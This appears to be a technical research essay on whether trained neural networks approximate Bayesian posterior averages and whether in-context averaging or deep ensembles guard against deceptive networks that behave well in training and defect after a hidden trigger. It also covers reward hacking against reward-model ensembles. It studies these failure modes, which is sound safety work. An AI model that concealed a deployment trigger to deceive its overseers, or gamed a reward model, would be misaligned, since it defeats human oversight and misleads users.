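The main theorem is at least falsifiable. Researchers could train many predictors, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many within a narrow band of loss would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare in such a band. Finding none would be weaker evidence in the claim's favor, because a search can miss a trigger for the same reason that training does.

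## Whether a trained network is a posterior draw, and whether it averages internally

The chance that a single network is dangerous depends on how training picks it, and training need not pick networks according to their posterior probabilities. In small experiments, training finds common functions with roughly the probability given by Bayes' rule, but these experiments don't cover networks that differ only on a rare trigger. A network can internally compute a posterior average over hypotheses about the data in its context and keep updating this average after deployment. It doesn't average over other settings of its own weights, so the internal average gives no protection if the network's actual weights are deceptive.

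### Training compared with an exact draw

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, starts from random weights and adjusts them at each step to reduce the loss on a small random batch of examples. Because the starting weights and the batches are random, repeated runs give different networks. If $\nu(g)$ is the probability that training produces network $g$, the formula for the expected regret of a single draw still holds with $\nu$ in place of the posterior weights.

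A procedure called guess and check draws a network exactly from the posterior, with the initialization distribution as the prior. It samples all the weights from that distribution and resamples them until the network classifies every training example correctly. This is infeasible for large datasets because almost no random network fits them.

An early comparison, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), analyzes SGD near one optimum. With a constant step size, SGD moves towards the optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the weights as they bounce approximates a posterior. But honest and deceptive networks may lie near different optima, and the analysis doesn't cover how often SGD ends up near each.

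In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole functions. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They used 10,000 training images, stopped once the network classified all of them correctly, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same 100 labels, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They repeated the training a million times and estimated each function's probability under SGD as the share of runs that produced it.

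Guess and check could not estimate the matching posterior probabilities with 10,000 training images, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that equals the distribution of random networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. They drew a million functions directly from its posterior with squared-error loss, but needed a further approximation with log loss.

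The two sets of probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, compared with 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues also found that the two sets of probabilities were correlated for image networks on pictures of clothing, a text network on film reviews, a small dataset about the ionosphere, and several variants of SGD. They concluded that the posterior is the main influence on which function SGD finds, and that settings such as batch size have a smaller effect.

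However, this design counts an honest network and a deceptive one with a hidden trigger as the same function unless the trigger is among the 100 test images. The method also can't estimate the probability of a function that turns up less than about once in a million runs. And agreement within a factor of ten still allows a large change in risk. If the posterior odds of a deceptive network are 1 to 99 and SGD favours deceptive networks by a factor of ten, the chance of getting one rises from 1% to about 9%.

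### Tests since 2024

The most obvious weakness of the 2020 experiments is that they rely on the infinite-width limit. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that results for infinitely wide networks don't directly apply to practical ones. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian sampling when they approximated the posterior of finite networks.

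Researchers later tested the volume hypothesis, which holds that most weight settings that fit the training data generalize well, so SGD finds good networks because they are common. Two of these tests appeared to conflict. Peleg and Hein (2024) used guess and check with at most 32 training examples and got worse networks than SGD does. Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation methods from physics with much more data, and in many of their models the typical low-loss network generalized about as well as one trained by SGD, or better.

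Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used small image classifiers with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights. Each weight was either +1 or −1, but there were still too many possible settings to check more than a tiny fraction of them. To estimate how many settings have a given training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk tends to reject moves into combinations of accuracies it has found to be common, which pushes it towards rare ones. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the strength of its bias against each one can be used to estimate how common that combination is.

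They then compared the typical network that fits all the training data with one trained by gradient descent, for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, across three architectures and two datasets. This supports the Bayesian picture for larger datasets, although 600 images are very few compared with the training data of a language model.

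The result is less reassuring for hidden triggers. If a trigger never occurs in training, no training example shows the correct behaviour on it, however large the dataset is. If the optimizer's biases matter most where data are scarce, they may strongly affect what a network does after a trigger.

The architecture also affects how close SGD comes to an exact draw. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network that multiplies several matrices together. It proves that guess and check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider, and that gradient descent then does better than guess and check. Guess and check generalizes better with more matrices, which correspond to more layers.

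Two other papers from 2025 propose weaker links between SGD and the posterior. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They find that within a local region, SGD settles into a tempered posterior, adjusted for which weight settings it can reach. Tempering makes the data count for more or less than Bayes' rule prescribes. This alone doesn't change the relative probability of two networks that fit the data equally well. The adjustment for reachability can change it, because SGD may reach one network more easily than the other.

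In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think that training real networks probably doesn't sample from the posterior. They endorse a weaker claim, that training ends in each basin with a probability proportional to the basin's total prior weight. A basin is the region of weight space from which training leads to the same low-loss area. The chance of a deceptive network then depends partly on how many poor starting points lead to it. If an honest and a deceptive network share a basin, we can't tell from this claim which one training will produce.

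Scherlis and Belrose also estimated the prior weight of a real language model, Pythia 31M. The probability that random initialization produces a network whose outputs diverge from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats is about $10^{-360{,}000{,}000}$, so $\ln(1/w)$ is about 830 million nats. An exact average over random networks could therefore lose that much before it predicted as well as this small model, which is 0.8 nats per prediction if spread over a billion predictions. The true figure may be lower, because the estimation method tends to underestimate the prior weight.

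Estimates like this are not yet precise enough to determine the ratio of deceptive to honest weight. To find the ratio of two such probabilities within a factor of ten, researchers would need to know both exponents to about one part in 360 million. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He wrote that if it takes a trillion bits to specify a model, he would not be surprised if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, which corresponds to the ratio of $2^{100}$ suggested there.

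### Christiano, Hubinger and Kosoy on whether training is Bayesian

In the same 2021 discussion, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy debated whether Bayesian guarantees are relevant to neural networks. Christiano thought that searching for a network resembles searching for the MAP hypothesis. He expected efficient algorithms in general to run one hypothesis most of the time, because running them all takes too much compute. A safety method that had to run every plausible hypothesis could multiply the compute needed for each prediction by the ratio of the weight on deceptive hypotheses to the weight on honest ones.

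Hubinger, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed that SGD has to do something approximately Bayesian, but he doubted that it inherits Bayesian error bounds. An ideal Bayesian learner gets those bounds by keeping a huge set of hypotheses and tracking how well each one predicts. SGD searches locally and returns whichever good model is easiest to find. If it finds a deceptive model first, a correct model elsewhere in the space doesn't help. Hubinger thought most of the danger comes from the ways SGD differs from perfect Bayesian inference.

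Kosoy rejected such a sharp contrast between SGD and Bayesian inference. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference in the sense that, relative to some sufficiently rich prior, there is a good bound on how much data it needs. She conceded that such a bound is hard to prove for a given algorithm and hard to turn into a safety guarantee. She considered the lack of a mathematical theory of deep learning a separate problem from deceptive hypotheses, which threaten even a perfect Bayesian learner.

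For a learner that keeps updating, the bound depends on which of these views is right. If Christiano is right, the MAP bound applies, and it grows like $1/w$ instead of $\ln(1/w)$. If Hubinger is right, we know of no bound. If Kosoy is right, there may be a bound close to that of the posterior average, but nobody has yet proved it for the algorithm in use.

The experiments of Mingard and colleagues count against reading the MAP analogy literally. A search that always found the most probable function would return the same one on every run, but their runs returned many functions, with frequencies close to the posterior probabilities. These experiments don't rule out Hubinger's concern, though, because a local search could sample ordinary functions in proportion to their posterior probabilities and still favour deceptive networks over honest ones that behave the same on the test images.

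Once developers fix the weights for deployment, nothing corrects the network after an error, so none of the three views gives a bound on total loss. Continued training would not automatically restore the bound for repeated draws, because gradient descent adjusts the current network after an error, while that bound requires replacing it with a new draw from the updated posterior.

### How a single network learns to average

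A network with fixed weights can still learn from its context, the text or data it receives as input. With the right training, its forecasts from that context are a posterior average.

Suppose a developer generates millions of sequences of coin tosses. For each sequence, a program picks the fair coin with probability 0.8 or the loaded coin with probability 0.2 and then tosses it repeatedly. A network learns to predict each toss from the earlier ones, scored by log loss. Among the sequences that start with three heads, 41% come from the fair coin and 59% from the loaded one, so the next toss is heads in 74% of them. To minimize its loss, the network must forecast 0.74 after three heads. That forecast equals the posterior average, although the developer never programmed Bayes' rule into the network or labeled the sequences by coin.

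The same argument works for any set of tasks. Let the developer draw each task $h$ with probability $w(h)$, and let $q$ be the network's forecasts. The expected loss over a sequence of length $T$ is

$$\sum_h w(h)\,\mathbf E_{x\sim h}\bigl[-\ln q(x_{1:T})\bigr]=\mathbf E_{x\sim\xi}\bigl[-\ln\xi(x_{1:T})\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,q).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is the divergence of the network's forecasts from the posterior average $\xi$, and is zero only if the two are identical. The best possible network therefore computes the posterior average, and its regret against any task in the training prior is at most $\ln(1/w(h))$, even though its weights never change.

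A real network only comes close to this minimum, and being close on average guarantees little about rare tasks. On a task with a prior weight of one in a million, the exact average has regret of at most 13.8 nats. A network could lose 1,000 nats more than that average on the task and add only 0.001 nats to the training objective, because the objective weights the task's loss by one in a million.

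Prior-fitted networks apply this method to practical prediction. Each is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, trained on synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior. Given a new dataset as context, the transformer outputs an approximate posterior average without running a separate model for each hypothesis.

### Checking the average against exact answers

To test whether trained networks compute this average, researchers have built small tasks, called Bayesian wind tunnels, for which they can calculate the exact posterior. In the first of these tasks, transformers tracked the exact posterior within a single known class of hypotheses. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made the class itself uncertain.

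One of their tasks uses 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15, and a hidden one-to-one function from this set to itself. Half the time, the function is a rotation, which adds the same number to every symbol and wraps around after 15. Otherwise, it is drawn from all the one-to-one functions. There are only 16 rotations but about $2\times10^{13}$ one-to-one functions. The network sees pairs of inputs and outputs and has to predict the output for the next input.

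If the first $k$ pairs all fit one rotation, the exact odds in favour of the rotation class are

$$\frac{P(\text{rotation}\mid k\text{ pairs})}{P(\text{any mapping}\mid k\text{ pairs})}=\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(16-j).$$

After one pair the odds are even, because any single pair fits some rotation. They rise to 15 to 1 in favor of a rotation after two pairs and 210 to 1 after three. The exact forecast averages over both classes, so after two pairs it gives the rotation's answer a probability of 0.942 and spreads the rest equally over the 13 other unused symbols.

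Dalal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.8 million weights on this task for 150,000 steps, with 64 new sequences at each step. The entropy of its forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, differed from the exact value by an average of 0.12 bits. In the run they describe, the network made no progress on identifying rotations for about 80,000 steps and then suddenly learned to identify them.

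The network did better on a task that needed no arithmetic, which was to recognize functions that swap the symbols in pairs, so that applying the function twice returns the original symbol. Its entropy error was about 0.01 bits across three training runs. When it had to distinguish these functions from ones that move symbols in cycles of three, its probability for the correct class differed from the exact posterior by less than 0.001 on average.

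But the same kind of network failed on rotations when the symbols were randomly relabelled in every sequence, even though a header in the context gave their order. The entropy error rose to 1.28 bits, and the implied probability of the rotation class was off by 0.92 on average, so the network made almost no use of that class. The exact posterior doesn't depend on how the symbols are labelled, so the error arose because the network hadn't learned the calculation. Increasing its size to 316 million weights didn't help. When the relabelling was the same in every sequence, the error was only 0.009 bits.

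If the function is a rotation, the exact average loses about 3.5 nats over a full sequence of 15 pairs, while a learner that leaves out the class of rotations and considers only arbitrary mappings loses 30.7 nats. The theory describes the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find even for a task with 16 symbols.

Two forecasts can have the same entropy but favour different symbols, so the class probabilities are better evidence of averaging than the entropy errors are. Dalal and colleagues also tested leading language models and found roughly Bayesian behaviour, but with errors about 55 times as large as the specially trained network's. They treat this figure as rough because they could see only the models' top five probabilities or a small number of samples.

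### Hypotheses in the context and hypotheses in the weights

In-context averaging can protect a network against deception by a source it reads. Suppose the training tasks include advisers who give good advice for a while and then start to lie. A network that averages correctly over these tasks will stop relying on such an adviser once the context shows that the advice was wrong. The regret bound limits the network's total loss, provided the true outcomes appear in the context.

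It does not protect anyone against the network itself. Writing $\theta$ for the network's weights, its forecast is

$$q_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\approx\sum_h w_t(h)\,h(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The sum runs over hypotheses about the sequence, while $\theta$ stays fixed. A rival setting $\theta'$ may compute the same sum on every training sequence and something else after a trigger. In the coin example, the trigger could be an exact alternation of heads and tails, starting with heads, over the first 40 tosses. The fair coin produces this pattern with probability $2^{-40}$, so the chance that it appears in ten million training sequences is less than one in 100,000. The two settings therefore almost certainly have the same training loss. Correct answers in the context after the trigger don't help, because $\theta'$ also determines how the network responds to them.

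Kosoy and Hubinger disagreed about whether careful training could rule out such a rival. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy proposed training a predictor only on synthetic environments drawn from a simplicity prior, which amounts to in-context learning with a prior chosen for safety. Training would reward accurate forecasts and penalize overconfident ones, and the predictor could defer to a human without penalty.

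Hubinger replied that good scores would not show what the trained network is trying to achieve. A deceptive network could behave well until it detected a sign of deployment, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a published number too hard to factor during training. Kosoy answered that a network trained only on synthetic worlds has almost no information about the real one. If the real world also resembles a draw from the training prior, deployment looks like one more training task. Testing the network in $n$ synthetic environments, each for as long as the planned deployment, would then reduce the chance of failure to the order of $1/n$.

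Hubinger doubted that the assumption could hold for a competitive system, because such a system needs real-world data, and almost any internet text contains clues such as the date. His objection is strong for language models, which learn from this kind of text. Kosoy's argument is stronger for a narrow predictor whose inputs developers can control. Even then, an attacker who can choose the inputs would break the assumption that deployment resembles a random draw from the training prior.

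### Training towards the average on purpose

A language model may learn to average in context as a side effect of predicting text. In Scientist AI, the average is the explicit target of training. In the version that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, one part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions by averaging over them. For data $D$, the target is

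$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{question},D)=\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,P(\text{yes}\mid\text{question},h),$$

where each $h$ is now a theory about the world.

Averaging matters here because the system is supposed to warn people about unlikely harms. Suppose theories with 95% of the weight imply that a drug is harmless, while the other 5% imply a 40% chance that it kills the patient. The target probability of death, averaged over the theories, is then 2%, and a safety rule that blocks any risk above 1% would stop the drug. A system that drew one theory and relied on it would approve the drug 95% of the time.

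The system can't go through every theory each time someone asks a question, so training has to build the average into the network's weights, as it does in the coin example. In the coin example and the wind tunnels, the network can be compared with exact answers. But nobody can calculate the exact posterior for theories about the real world, so developers can't directly measure how far the network is from it. They can only choose a training objective that the exact posterior would minimize.

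## Deep ensembles as an approximation to the posterior average

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts, and so averages over different settings of a network's weights. Its regret bound compares it only with the networks it contains, and the bound stays small only if the ensemble gives the better networks more influence as feedback arrives. If every network in it is deceptive, averaging doesn't help. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on how often separate training runs go wrong together, which experiments on ordinary networks measure only indirectly.

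Researchers had long combined networks to improve accuracy when *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using them to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. The method trains each network with a proper scoring rule, a loss that a forecaster minimizes by reporting its true probabilities. Log loss is one example. If $g_1,\dots,g_K$ are the trained networks, the ensemble forecasts

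$$q(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The weights in this formula are all $1/K$, and they normally stay there however well or badly each network does later.

### What remains of the regret bound

If the learner instead treats the $K$ networks as hypotheses, each with prior weight $1/K$, and updates those weights by Bayes' rule during deployment, mixture dominance limits its total regret against any member to $\ln K$ nats. For ten networks, that is about 2.3 nats, however long the system runs.

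With fixed equal weights, dominance holds only within each step. The ensemble gives the correct symbol at least $1/K$ of the probability that member $g_k$ gives it, so it can lose up to $\ln K$ more than that member every time:

$$\text{Regret}_T(g_k)\le T\ln K.$$

For ten networks over 1,000 steps, the limit is 2,303 nats. The table shows both versions applied to the 1,000 steps after the trigger in the running example.

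| Honest networks out of ten | Loss over 1,000 steps with reweighting, in nats | Loss with fixed equal weights, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.105 | 105 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 692 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2,294 |
| 0 | 6,908 | 6,908 |

A learner that reweights needs only one honest network, although it still gets the first step after the trigger wrong if the other nine defect together. If no network is honest, both learners still satisfy their bounds but lose 6.9 nats on every step, because the bounds measure their loss only relative to that of deceptive members.

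Reweighting the members by their performance on the training data wouldn't achieve the same thing. Honest and deceptive networks that fit the data equally well would keep equal weights. In practice, separately trained networks differ slightly in fit, and Bayes' rule adds up those differences over the whole dataset. If one network's average loss is lower by 0.001 nats on 50,000 examples, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. The ensemble would in effect become a single network, which might be a deceptive one. To get the $\ln K$ bound, a learner should therefore start deployment with equal weights and reweight from there, which requires seeing the correct answers.

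### The networks an ensemble leaves out

The exact posterior average gives some weight to every hypothesis in the class, including ones that training rarely produces, while an ensemble contains only the networks its training runs produced. If each run independently produces an honest network with probability $s$, an ensemble of $K$ networks contains no honest one with probability $(1-s)^K$.

When honest hypotheses hold 1% of the posterior weight, the exact average loses at most 4.6 nats after the trigger. If 1% of training runs produce an honest network, an ensemble of ten has no honest member 90% of the time. The developer would need 299 networks for a 95% chance of including an honest one.

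In general, the required number of ensemble members is about $3/s$, where $s$ is the honest share, while the exact average's regret grows only with $\log(1/s)$. The discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* suggests odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 against an honest network. At those odds, the exact average would lose about 69 nats, and no feasible ensemble would contain an honest member.

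### Independent runs and shared causes

An ensemble looks much better if most runs are honest. Suppose each run is deceptive with probability 0.1, all deceptive networks defect on the same trigger, and the system follows the majority of 11 networks. If the runs are independent, at least six are deceptive with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}0.1^k\,0.9^{11-k}\approx0.0003,$$

or 0.03%. If the runs always turn out alike, the probability is 10%, the same as for a single network.

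Averaging probabilities with fixed weights reduces the loss less than reweighting does. Under the same assumptions, a single network has an expected loss of 691 nats over the thousand steps. An equal-weight average of ten independent networks has an expected loss of about 111 nats, and reweighting the networks reduces this to about 0.11. If all ten always turn out alike, the expected loss is 691 nats with or without reweighting.

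Even a small amount of dependence removes most of the vote's advantage. Suppose that with probability 0.1 a common cause makes all 11 runs turn out alike, and otherwise they are independent. Each run is still deceptive 10% of the time, but a majority is now deceptive about 1% of the time, 35 times as often as under full independence. Adding more networks cannot bring this below 1%, because the common cause alone makes every network deceptive 1% of the time.

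The common cause can be the training recipe, meaning the architecture, data and training method. Runs of a fixed recipe with independent random seeds are independent, but the developer doesn't know how often that recipe produces deceptive networks. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it nearly always does and a 90% chance that it almost never does, a second run with a new seed adds almost no protection. Changing the data or architecture might help, but only if the change also affects whatever makes networks deceptive.

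If each run is deceptive with probability 0.9, ten independent runs include at least one honest network about 65% of the time. A single honest network would lose a majority vote, so it matters only if the learner reweights the networks based on feedback or takes no action when they disagree.

An ensemble would be safer if its deceptive networks had different triggers. If all 11 networks are deceptive but each has its own trigger, only one defects at a time and the other ten outvote it. But Cohen expects a good share of treacherous models to err at similar times, because some moments offer more to gain than others. This helps in his setting, because a learner that updates can discard all of them after one error, but an ensemble with fixed weights keeps the same networks, which can defect together again.

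A commenter in that discussion worried that networks with the same architecture and training data may also share odd errors, without any coordination between them, so an ensemble may fail to represent the human demonstrator at all. The commenter would still trust an ensemble more than a single network. Cohen agreed that errors may be correlated and said he claimed to have solved the problem only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

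### Comparison with the true posterior average

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested how close an ensemble comes to the posterior average of a real network. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior density. If the simulation runs long enough, the particle's positions are samples from the posterior.

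The method needs too much computation for normal use. Izmailov and colleagues used 512 specialized chips, and their main experiment took the equivalent of 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The network was a 20-layer image classifier, and the training data were 40,960 small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Three separate runs of the sampler, called chains, yielded 720 posterior samples. The researchers compared the average over these samples with an ensemble of 50 ordinarily trained networks.

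They measured agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images on which two predictors choose the same class, and total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. They also tested the networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption. The HMC column shows how well one chain matches the other two and indicates the best match one could expect.

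| Measure | HMC | Ensemble of 50 | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, normal images | 94.0% | 91.5% | 85.5% |
| Total variation, normal images | 0.074 | 0.115 | 0.190 |
| Accuracy, normal images | 89.6% | 88.5% | 83.4% |
| Agreement, corrupted images | 86.0% | 79.3% | 72.0% |
| Total variation, corrupted images | 0.133 | 0.220 | 0.334 |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 70.9% | 77.0% | 71.0% |

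The ensemble is clearly closer to the posterior average than a single network is. It is also closer than a standard variational method, which fits a simple distribution around one solution and reached 88.8% agreement on normal images. But the ensemble's agreement falls short of HMC's by 2.5 percentage points on normal images and by 6.7 on corrupted ones. The approximation is therefore worse on inputs that differ from the training data, where deceptive hypotheses would defect.

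A total variation of 0.115 is also large by the standards of the regret bound. If the exact average gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and the ensemble gives it 0.785, the ensemble loses an extra 0.14 nats, which would add up to 137 nats over a thousand such predictions. This illustrates the scale and is not an estimate, because the differences needn't all fall on the right label, and sometimes the ensemble gives that label more probability than the exact average does.

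On corrupted images, the ensemble was six points more accurate than the posterior average, and at high levels of corruption even a single network was more accurate than the posterior average. Izmailov and colleagues found this surprising because people often recommend Bayesian methods for this kind of distribution shift. The result doesn't contradict the regret bound, because the averages in this experiment stopped updating after training. But it does show that the exact posterior average can generalize worse than its approximation when it receives no feedback.

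Some posterior samples disagreed sharply. For certain test images, one chain moved back and forth between giving the true label a probability near 1 and near 0. Averaging such overconfident networks can still produce well-calibrated forecasts, while a single draw would sometimes give a wrong label high probability.

HMC itself is an imperfect reference. Its chains agreed well in their predictions but less well in their weights, and Izmailov and colleagues note that no one can be sure such a sampler has converged. In theory, it could miss a region that contains most of the posterior probability. If honest and deceptive networks lay in two separate regions, both the ensemble and the sampler could miss one of the two.

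Later researchers varied the members of the ensemble. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) combines ensembles with methods such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. In several settings, this approximated the posterior better than an ordinary ensemble did. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) studies ensembles in which each member is an approximate posterior around one trained network. When the ensembles were large enough, ordinary ones generally did as well as these or better on data like the training data. Exploring the area around each network therefore seems to add little on such data, though it could still matter for data unlike the training data.

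### Bayesian averaging with a prior chosen afterwards

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argue that an ensemble doesn't merely approximate a posterior average but is one exactly. In empirical Bayes, the learner chooses its prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance. One way to do so is to choose the prior $\pi$ that maximizes the marginal likelihood, the average probability that the hypotheses give to the data $D$:

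$$p_\pi(D)=\mathbf E_{\theta\sim\pi}\bigl[p(D\mid\theta)\bigr].$$

If any prior is allowed, the best one puts all its weight on the networks that fit the data best. These networks all give the data the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the posterior equals the prior. A prior with weight $1/K$ on each of $K$ best-fitting networks therefore yields exactly the equal-weight ensemble.

Suppose networks A and B each give the training data a probability of 0.01 and network C gives it 0.005. Splitting the weight equally between A and B gives the maximum marginal likelihood, 0.01, but so does putting all the weight on A or all of it on B. Moving any weight to C would reduce it. If A is honest and B is deceptive, this method of choosing a prior doesn't favor either one.

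The result therefore offers little protection against deception. A single best-fitting network satisfies the same theorem, and so does an ensemble of deceptive networks. The theorem also assumes that every run reaches the best possible fit, which real training only approaches. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues aim only to establish the formal connection, and they describe the resulting prior as particularly strong.

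### An ensemble or one larger network

Running ten networks takes about ten times as much compute as running one, so a developer could use the same compute to run a larger network instead. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, report that in recent experiments, ensembles often have no inherent advantage over the larger network. They explain why using random feature regression, a simplified model that passes the input through a layer of random, fixed features and trains only the weights that combine them.

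When such a model has more features than training examples, it can fit the training data exactly, so averaging several of them changes nothing on that data. Dern and colleagues prove that an infinite ensemble of these models makes the same prediction at every input as a single model with infinitely many features. Finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters. These results are exact when there is no penalty on large weights and approximate when the penalty is small. Averaging usually does improve the predictions of small models that cannot fit the data exactly.

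The equality holds at every input, so in this model an ensemble offers no extra protection on unusual inputs either. But the training method here has only one solution once the random features are fixed, whereas a deep network has many that fit equally well, so an ensemble of deep networks could contain both honest and deceptive ones. The theorem therefore gives us less reason to expect better accuracy from ensembles, but it doesn't show whether separate training runs of a deep network would share a hidden trigger.

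### How much training runs differ

In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy suggested that running SGD from different random starts might yield something like the most probable hypotheses in the posterior. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process probably behave very similarly. He predicted that the variance between them would keep falling as networks got larger.

Variance here measures how far the predictions of individual runs lie from the average prediction of all runs. If $y$ is the correct number, $g(x)$ is one run's prediction and $\bar g(x)$ is the average, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

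$$\mathbf E\bigl[(g(x)-y)^2\bigr]=\underbrace{(\bar g(x)-y)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbf E\bigl[(g(x)-\bar g(x))^2\bigr]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Averaging $K$ independent runs divides the variance by $K$ and does not change the bias, so averaging helps very little if the variance is already close to zero.

Suppose the correct output after a trigger is 1 and deceptive networks output 0. If 10% of runs are deceptive, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so a very large ensemble removes 90% of the expected squared error. If 90% are deceptive, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is still 0.09, so it removes only 10%. If all are deceptive, the variance is zero and the ensemble removes none of the error. Low variance therefore shows only that the runs give similar outputs, which may all be wrong.

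Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) had already found evidence for Hubinger's prediction. They measured bias and variance on four classification and regression tasks and found that both can fall as the number of parameters grows. This held across several gradient-based optimizers, and it contradicts the traditional expectation that larger models have lower bias but higher variance.

*Calibrated Chaos* (2023) finds that repeated training runs of an image classifier score differently on a given test set mostly because of luck with the particular images. A run that does unusually well on one part of the test set does no better than other runs on another part. Across the whole distribution the images come from, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy between runs is only 0.033 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.034 for the much larger ImageNet.

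Training runs with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Ensembles of separately trained networks tend to be calibrated, so of the images that about 70% of the networks label as cats, about 70% show cats. The networks disagree about every one of these images, even if they all have the same overall accuracy. *Calibrated Chaos* proves from this calibration that some variation in test scores is unavoidable.

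A rare trigger could go unnoticed even when accuracy differs this little between runs. If half of the runs had a trigger that appears in one input in a million, their accuracy would change by at most about 1/300 of the standard deviation between runs.

Results from 2026 suggest that variance may not fall quickly in every task. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an experiment in which transformers learned to imitate steepest descent, an optimizer that repeatedly moves downhill, on a simple bowl-shaped loss. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. This is only weak evidence against Hubinger's prediction, because variance can come from sources other than differences between training runs.

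The prediction fits the evidence on accuracy for ordinary test data fairly well. It is much less certain for behaviour on a trigger that never appears in training, since the training data don't determine that behaviour. The runs could differ there, or they could agree because their shared architecture and optimizer bias them towards the same answer.

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so many models start from the weights of another, which adds another source of dependence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, analyses at least five public versions of the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B. A hidden trigger in the base model could survive in every member of an ensemble of such versions, even if the ensemble looks diverse. The networks share their starting weights as well as a recipe, so a new random seed for the later training doesn't make them independent.

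### Reward models under optimization pressure

Tests on randomly chosen inputs may understate shared errors, because a capable system or an attacker can search for inputs on which the whole ensemble fails. Reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers, provide a practical test. Developers train the language model to get high scores, and it may find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

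An ensemble of reward models averages several scores for each answer. Coste and colleagues (2023), who used artificially generated preference labels, argued that such ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human labels, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. It also examined several real reward hacks that the ensembles did not prevent.

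The 2023 work distinguishes ensembles whose members differ in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, from those whose members differ only in fine-tuning, the later training on human preferences. Members with the same pretraining start from the same internal representations of text, so their disagreement can reflect uncertainty about a limited set of human comparisons but not about which representations pretraining might have produced. *Helping or Herding?* makes the same criticism of methods that calculate a range of plausible rewards and optimize for the worst case within it.

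Averaging reward models reduces the problem without removing it. Suppose each model's score is the answer's true quality plus a normally distributed error shared by all the models, with standard deviation 0.5, and another of its own, with standard deviation 1. Averaging ten models reduces the standard deviation of the total error from 1.12 to 0.59. If someone then picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good answers, a single model overrates the chosen answer by 3.6 on average, and the ensemble overrates it by 1.9. Adding more models could reduce this only to 1.6, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error, and picking the highest score still favors answers for which that error is large and positive.

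Reward hacking differs from deception because a reward model doesn't have to behave well in training to fail later. But it shows that networks can share exploitable errors without coordinating. The members of an ensemble could also share errors that an attacker could find by trying many possible trigger phrases.

### Deliberately deceptive networks

None of the ensemble experiments discussed here used networks deliberately trained to deceive. The experiments measure accuracy, calibration, closeness to a posterior and resistance to reward hacking. They therefore don't estimate the chance that a second run is deceptive given that the first one is, which is the number the independence arithmetic depends on most.

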